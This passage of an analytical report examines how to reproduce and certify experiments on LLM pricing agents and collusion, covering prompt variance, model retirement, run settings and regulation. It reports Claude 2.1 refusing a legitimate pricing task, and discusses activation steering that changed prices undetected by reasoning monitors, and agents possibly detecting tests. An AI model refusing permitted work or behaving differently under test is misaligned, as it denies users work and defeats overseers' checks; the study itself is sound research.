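| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
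| Model B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Both models have an average score of 0.50, and an *EconEvals*-style reliability of 0.80 with every prompt. To find how much the prompts really matter, one takes the variance of the five averages and subtracts the part that chance differences between runs would produce:

variance between prompts = variance of the prompt averages − (variance between runs / runs per prompt).

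For model A, this is 0.0037 − 0.20²/10, or slightly below zero. Chance alone could explain the differences between its prompts, so the best estimate of their effect is zero. For model B, it is 0.136 − 0.004 = 0.132, a standard deviation of 0.36. A careful report would give both models a score of 0.50, with no detectable spread between prompts for model A and a spread of 0.36 and a range from 0.05 to 0.90 for model B.

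The example also shows that when a model is sensitive to wording, most of the uncertainty comes from having tried so few prompts, so a limited budget is better spent on more prompts than on more runs of each. If the five prompts are a sample of those that firms might write, the standard error of model B's average is √(0.136/5), or 0.165. Increasing the number of runs per prompt from 10 to 100 would reduce it only to 0.163, while doubling the number of prompts, with 10 runs each, would reduce it to 0.117.

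The choice of prompts would still affect the result. A researcher who wrote ten variations on P1 would find a high average and a small spread. It would be better to ask people who set prices for a living to write the instructions, without telling them what the experiment is about. A regulator might care less about the average than about how many ordinary prompts lead to high prices. With model B, three of the five prompts score above 0.50, and two of those score at least 0.80.

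Competing firms would usually write their own prompts, so the experiment should also pair agents that have different prompts. Five prompts make 15 possible pairs, and only five of those use the same prompt twice. GPT-4 agents given P1 charged less against an agent given P2 than against each other, so a score from same-prompt pairs alone could overstate prices in a market where each firm wrote its own prompt.

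## What it takes to reproduce a prompt effect

Other teams can repeat the comparison of P1 and P2 in three ways. In an exact rerun, they keep the model, text and settings the same, so that only chance differs. If the gap between the prompts disappears, the original result was probably luck or depended on an unreported setting. In a transfer test, they give the same text to another model. If the gap doesn't appear, this shows only that the effect doesn't extend to that model. In a rewording test, they express the idea behind a prompt, such as a reminder that undercutting increases sales, in new sentences. If the effect disappears, the original prices may be right but the explanation for them is probably wrong.

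Most published studies are transfer tests. Only Garra's compares P1 with P2, because the others gave new models P1 alone. Lee and Park came closest to testing a rewording, but their two prompts differed in whether they included the reminder. No independent team seems to have published an exact rerun. The closest substitutes are the original team's variations on GPT-4, with random demand and with unequal products, in which P1 agents again charged more than P2 agents.

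### Whether the original model still exists

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4-0613, a date-stamped version of GPT-4, which they distinguish from later releases such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. If a paper names only "GPT-4", other researchers can't tell which model to call.

An exact rerun of their main experiment is probably no longer possible. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide for software developers, lists GPT-4-0613 for shutdown on October 23, 2026. The guide's publisher checked its dates against OpenAI's documentation in July, so OpenAI may have postponed the shutdown since then. According to the guide, requests for a retired model will fail rather than go to a newer model.

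OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard API, which doesn't rule out special access. OpenAI supported the GPT-4 study through its Researcher Access Program and could presumably give researchers access to the old model in a similar way.

The same problem will affect most of the newer experiments. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. *Deprecation notice* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an email announcing a batch of shutdowns over the following three to six months. Peer review can easily take longer than that. Researchers can partly protect their work by publishing every prompt and reply, which would let others recalculate the averages and look for coding errors, but not produce new runs.

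### Settings that can change the result

A replication also needs the details of the program around the model. The table lists the main ones in the GPT-4 study.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 1, the default |
| Attempts per price | Up to 10 |
| Notes | Two files, which the agent rewrites each period |
| Currency unit | Cost of 1, 3.2 or 10, with seven runs per prompt at each |
| Price ceiling | 2.34 times the monopoly price |
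| Place of the prefix | User message in the main runs, system prompt in some later ones |

At a temperature of 1, the same prompt can produce different prices, and an early difference enters both agents' histories. A rerun is therefore unlikely to reproduce a particular price path, but many runs should produce a similar spread of final prices.

#### Retries and refusals

The program queries the model again if a reply doesn't fit the template, and stops the run after 10 failures in a row. With one seller, GPT-4 needed a retry 0.3 percent of the time, or about once per 300-period run. GPT-3.5 needed one 9 percent of the time. Retries matter little at GPT-4's rate, but they could bias the results for a model whose rejected replies tend to contain different prices from its accepted ones.

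Retry limits matter more when a model refuses the task, because they can determine whether a study reports the model's prices or its refusal to set them. Refusals ended two of Claude 2.1's three single-seller runs, in periods 2 and 6, and in one refusal the model objected that pricing advice could be used to take advantage of consumers. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests at random. With 10 attempts per price, it has a 75 percent chance of finishing 300 periods. With three attempts, each period has a one-in-eight chance of ending the run, so the model would almost never finish.

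#### Memory

GPT-4 succeeded in 12 single-seller runs with both note files and in 6 with neither, a drop that would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Either file alone appears to be enough, since agents succeeded in all 12 runs without the INSIGHTS file and in 11 without the PLANS file.

Fish and colleagues erased the agents' notes but still asked the agents to write them, so that every agent had equal room to think before choosing a price. A replication that also dropped the request would change both the agents' access to their notes and their room to think. The test used only one seller, so it doesn't show how the notes affect the gap between prompts P1 and P2.

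#### Currency and ceiling

A replication with a cost of $1 in every run would be simpler than one with three currency units, but it would support a narrower claim.

An ambiguous description of the ceiling can lead to a different experiment. The March 2024 version of the paper states that the ceiling is a random multiple of the monopoly price, between 1.5 and 2.5. This seems to mean a new draw for each run, which would give ceilings from $2.89 to $4.81 at a cost of $1. The 2026 version gives a fixed multiple of 2.34. The agents' notes support the fixed multiple. They mention ceilings of $4.51 and $14.44, which are the same multiple in two currency units. Riemer and colleagues used $2.89, the bottom of the published range, in what they describe as the same prompting scheme without the notes.

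#### System prompt or user message

In the March 2024 version, Fish and colleagues say they did not use the system prompt in the pricing experiments "for technical reasons". They later used it for the memory test and the GPT-5.2 runs. As the only seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price whether the prefix was in the system prompt or the user message, so moving the prefix doesn't stop the agent from pricing well. It could still change how strongly the agent responds to the prefix.

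A direct test would put P1 and P2 in each position on a single model. With 21 runs per condition, that takes 84 runs. Until someone does this, a difference between two studies in the size of the prompt effect could come from the position of the text instead of the model.

### Errors in the published prompts

The GPT-4 paper prints its prompts in full, which most studies don't do, but its sample prompts don't match its definitions of P1 and P2. Both sample pricing prompts include a sentence instructing the agent to "pay careful attention to how the competitor is pricing" and to respond in the way that maximises profit. Neither P1 nor P2 contains that sentence. The sample prefix otherwise matches P2, with this sentence replacing the reminder about undercutting.

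The same examples appear in the March 2024 version, so the mismatch is not a recent editing mistake. They may come from a pilot or an earlier draft of P2. It would be more serious if some of the main runs used this text, because an instruction to respond to the competitor could affect how closely agents follow each other's prices, which the regression on P1 and P2 measures. The original request logs would show which text the main runs used.

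The March 2024 appendix also swapped the labels of the two auction prompts, so its A1 was the main paper's A2. Anyone who copied the prompts with those labels would have found the opposite effect. The 2026 version corrects the labels. Releasing the program that builds the prompts would prevent such mistakes, because other researchers could generate the prompts themselves instead of copying them from a PDF.

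### Why the run is the unit of evidence

A 300-period run with two firms produces 600 prices, but they are not independent. Each agent sees up to 100 past periods and its own notes, so a high price in one period makes a high price in the next more likely. The firms also see each other's prices. Fish and colleagues therefore average each run over its last 50 periods and use only one firm per run in their significance tests.

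The cost of ignoring the problem is easy to calculate. If m prices come from each run and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n prices contain about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The last 50 periods of 21 runs contain 1,050 prices for one firm. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth

1,050 / (1 + 49 × 0.9) ≈ 23

independent prices, hardly more than the number of runs. An analysis that treated all 1,050 as independent would make the standard error almost seven times too small, and could easily turn noise into a significant result. Longer runs can show whether prices keep changing, but only more runs can show how often a market ends up at a given price.

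### Why two prompts are only two wordings

Running each prompt more times will eventually show whether P1 and P2 lead to different prices on a given model, but not whether reminders about undercutting cause lower prices. Every P2 run uses the same reminder and surrounding text, so a price difference could also come from an accident of phrasing or from the other ways the two prompts differ.

To test the general claim, researchers need several prompts with the reminder and several without, and should treat each prompt's average price as one observation. Suppose they write three of each, and all three with the reminder lead to lower prices than all three without. If the reminder had no effect, a complete split in either direction would still occur in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10 percent of the time. With four of each, it would occur in 2 of 70, or about 3 percent. Four prompts of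 each kind is the minimum for a significant result at the usual 5 percent level with this simple test, however many times each prompt is run.

#### Separating wording, model and chance

The following invented example has two models, two wordings and two runs of each combination. The entries are final prices.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.80, 2.00 | 1.60, 1.80 |
| Model B | 1.70, 1.90 | 1.30, 1.50 |

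The average of all eight prices is 1.70. Squaring each price's distance from that average and adding the results gives 0.36, which divides into four parts:

- **Wording:** the averages for the two wordings are 1.85 and 1.55, each 0.15 from 1.70. This contributes 8 × 0.15² = 0.18.
- **Model:** the averages for the two models are 1.80 and 1.60, which contributes 8 × 0.10² = 0.08.
- **Combination:** wording changes model B's price by 0.40 and model A's by only 0.20. Each cell's average is therefore 0.05 away from what the wording and model effects would give if they simply added together, which contributes 8 × 0.05² = 0.02.
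- **Run:** each price is 0.10 from the average of its own cell, which contributes 8 × 0.10² = 0.08.

Wording accounts for half of the total. Chance differences between runs inflate the first three parts too, by about 0.02 each in this example. The combination's whole contribution could therefore be chance, and there is no good evidence that the models respond differently to the wording. With only one wording, the researchers could not calculate the first or third part.

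These figures still describe only two wordings. Even if unlimited runs had established their average prices exactly, at 1.85 and 1.55, the estimated standard deviation between wordings would be 0.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 6.8. This assumes that average prices are normally distributed across wordings. The upper end exceeds any price an agent could sensibly charge. Ten wordings with the same estimated standard deviation would narrow the interval to between 0.15 and 0.39.

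### A consultancy's longer runs

*Policing an Invisible Handshake*, by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues at the consultancy Keystone, tested whether high prices last beyond 300 periods. They gave P1 to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, and ran eight duopolies with each for 3,000 periods. Prices fell over time and generally settled near the Nash price. O3-mini took 500 to 700 periods to get there, while GPT-4o took longer and sometimes hadn't settled by the end.

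Bagaria and colleagues present this as contrary to the GPT-4 result and suggest that more advanced models are less likely to overcharge. But they changed both the model and the length of the run. They report that o3-mini needed at least 500 periods to reach the Nash price, so its prices might well have still been above that level at the end of a 300-period run. GPT-4 might also have reached the Nash price in 3,000 periods.

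Run length could also explain why their result differs from that of *EconEvals*, in which GPT-4o had the highest collusiveness score of seven models after 300 periods. The Keystone team could check this by reporting the average price in periods 251 to 300 of its existing runs.

GPT-4o's results need particular caution because the model found the monopoly price in only 33 percent of single-seller runs, compared with 100 percent for o3-mini. The 33 percent figure is also unclear, since the post shows eight such runs per model and no number out of eight gives 33 percent. The post describes and plots the duopoly prices but gives no averages. The experiment used only P1 as a prefix, so it can't show whether longer runs shrink the gap between P1 and P2.

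If the decline is real, its importance depends on how often firms change their prices. Hourly pricing would get through 700 periods in about a month, but daily pricing would take almost two years, during which customers would be paying the higher prices. Bagaria and colleagues make a similar point about industries that adjust prices less often.

### Models that researchers can keep

Open-weight models avoid the retirement problem because anyone can download and store the trained parameters. Riemer and colleagues used such a model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and released their code. Another team could rerun their 20 markets per prompt in ten years if it still has suitable hardware and software. It could also add prompts and know it was testing them on the same model.

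However, their experiment cannot replace a rerun of the GPT-4 study, because it uses neither P1 nor P2 and differs in its notes, starting prices, ceiling and scoring. The 7B model also struggled as a lone seller, so even a perfectly reproducible result from it might reveal little about models firms would want to use.

Garra's study is more useful for this purpose because it used both original prompts, P1 and P2, on DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model with public weights. The model is far too large for an ordinary computer, but a university or regulator could rent enough hardware to run it. This makes the study's comparison of the two prompts the best available candidate for an exact rerun.

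### Certifying agents by their behaviour

Reproducibility matters in practice if regulators rely on such tests. Riemer and colleagues propose requiring firms to obtain a certificate, based on how the agent behaves in simulated markets, before letting a reasoning model make market decisions. They argue that neither a firm's prompt nor a model's written reasoning is reliable evidence of collusion.

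To test the point about reasoning, the researchers altered the 7B model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. They replayed earlier runs to find the 50 moments that most increased later profit and the 50 that most reduced it. From the model's reasoning at those moments, they calculated an adjustment that could push its pricing towards competition or collusion. The strongest push towards competition gave an average price of 1.494, and the strongest towards collusion gave 1.766, with a collusion index of 0.78.

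The same model then judged the agents' reasoning, estimating the probability that they were colluding. Its estimate stayed between 32 and 34 percent throughout. A panel of seven judge models also failed to detect the change. This is good evidence that prices can change without a visible change in the reasoning, though the adjustment was artificial and doesn't show how often that happens in unaltered agents.

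The proposed certificate requires tests that stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. The agent must face a variety of competitors, including copies of itself, and must price rationally near the Nash level. A low profit index isn't enough, since the 7B agents that received the cartel description had an index close to 0 but charged more than the monopoly price on average.

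#### How one prompt can mislead a certifier

The certificate would apply to a fixed prompt template, and adding a system prompt or retraining the model would void it. Without that condition, a test could be badly misleading. If a certifier had tested Garra's DeepSeek-V3.1 agents only with P2, it would have found no overcharging in their average price, and the firm could have switched to P1 without changing the model.

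A firm could also test several prompt wordings and choose one that passes by luck. Suppose each wording leads to high prices on average but has a 20 percent chance of passing a short test. If the firm tries ten such wordings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The certifier should therefore repeat the test with new runs after the firm has chosen its prompt.

Fixing the template answers most of this objection, because the certificate then covers only the text the certifier tested. Riemer and colleagues call this narrow certification. A narrow certificate might cover one product, prompt, price range and region. It would be expensive to maintain if firms edit their prompts often, and one for a hosted model would lose its value when the provider retired that model.

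Even with a fixed template, agents that keep notes write part of their next prompt themselves, and the implantation experiment showed that changing those notes can change the price. The test should therefore last long enough for the notes to develop. Agents that rewrite their own standing instructions, as in Tian's experiment, would need a new certificate after every revision.

The alternative is to sample prompts. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, recommend "linguistic stress tests", in which firms simulate a market with several formulations of the prompt before using an agent. A certifier could draw these at random from prompts that firms actually use. If n prompts all pass, the highest failure rate f that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

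(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

If ten sampled prompts all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 passes, assuming each prompt is run enough times to classify it correctly. Sampling also doesn't protect against a firm that deliberately searches for one of the few prompts that fail. A broad certificate based on sampled prompts would therefore still need a rule about which changes require another test.

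Neither approach helps if the agent detects that it is being tested. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions only under test conditions. They suggest checking a model's internal activations for signs that it detects the test. For a hosted model, that would require the provider's cooperation.

### Regulating the instructions themselves

A regulator might prefer to control the wording directly. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring or banning certain phrases, but warn that regulation is difficult because the link between a model's instructions and its behaviour is opaque. P1 illustrates the problem, since its distinctive clause tells the agent not to undermine profitability, an instruction any law-abiding firm might write.

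They also describe sellers who, in good faith, ask the model beforehand whether it would lead them to collude. ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked it this in March 2024. That answer can't replace a market test, though a seller might find it reassuring.

Jain and Kiran found that apparently harmless language may lead to market division sooner than aggressive language. They had pairs of Google Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make. The agents had divided the market after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but had only partly done so after five when it was about dominating the competition. The article describes a single ten-round simulation for each prompt, so the difference could easily be chance. If it held up, a ban on aggressive language could make market division more likely.

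Requiring a particular sentence in prompts carries a similar risk, since the instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5.4's prices but raised the 7B model's. A regulator would have to test the sentence on every model the rule covered, including new models as they came out.

Jain and Kiran also want firms to disclose their pricing prompts. This seems more workable than a list of approved phrases, because the regulator wouldn't need to know in advance which words matter. The disclosure should include the dated model version, the settings and the agent's notes, so that the regulator can run the agent and vary its instructions. If the model is hosted, the regulator would have to do this before the provider shuts it down.
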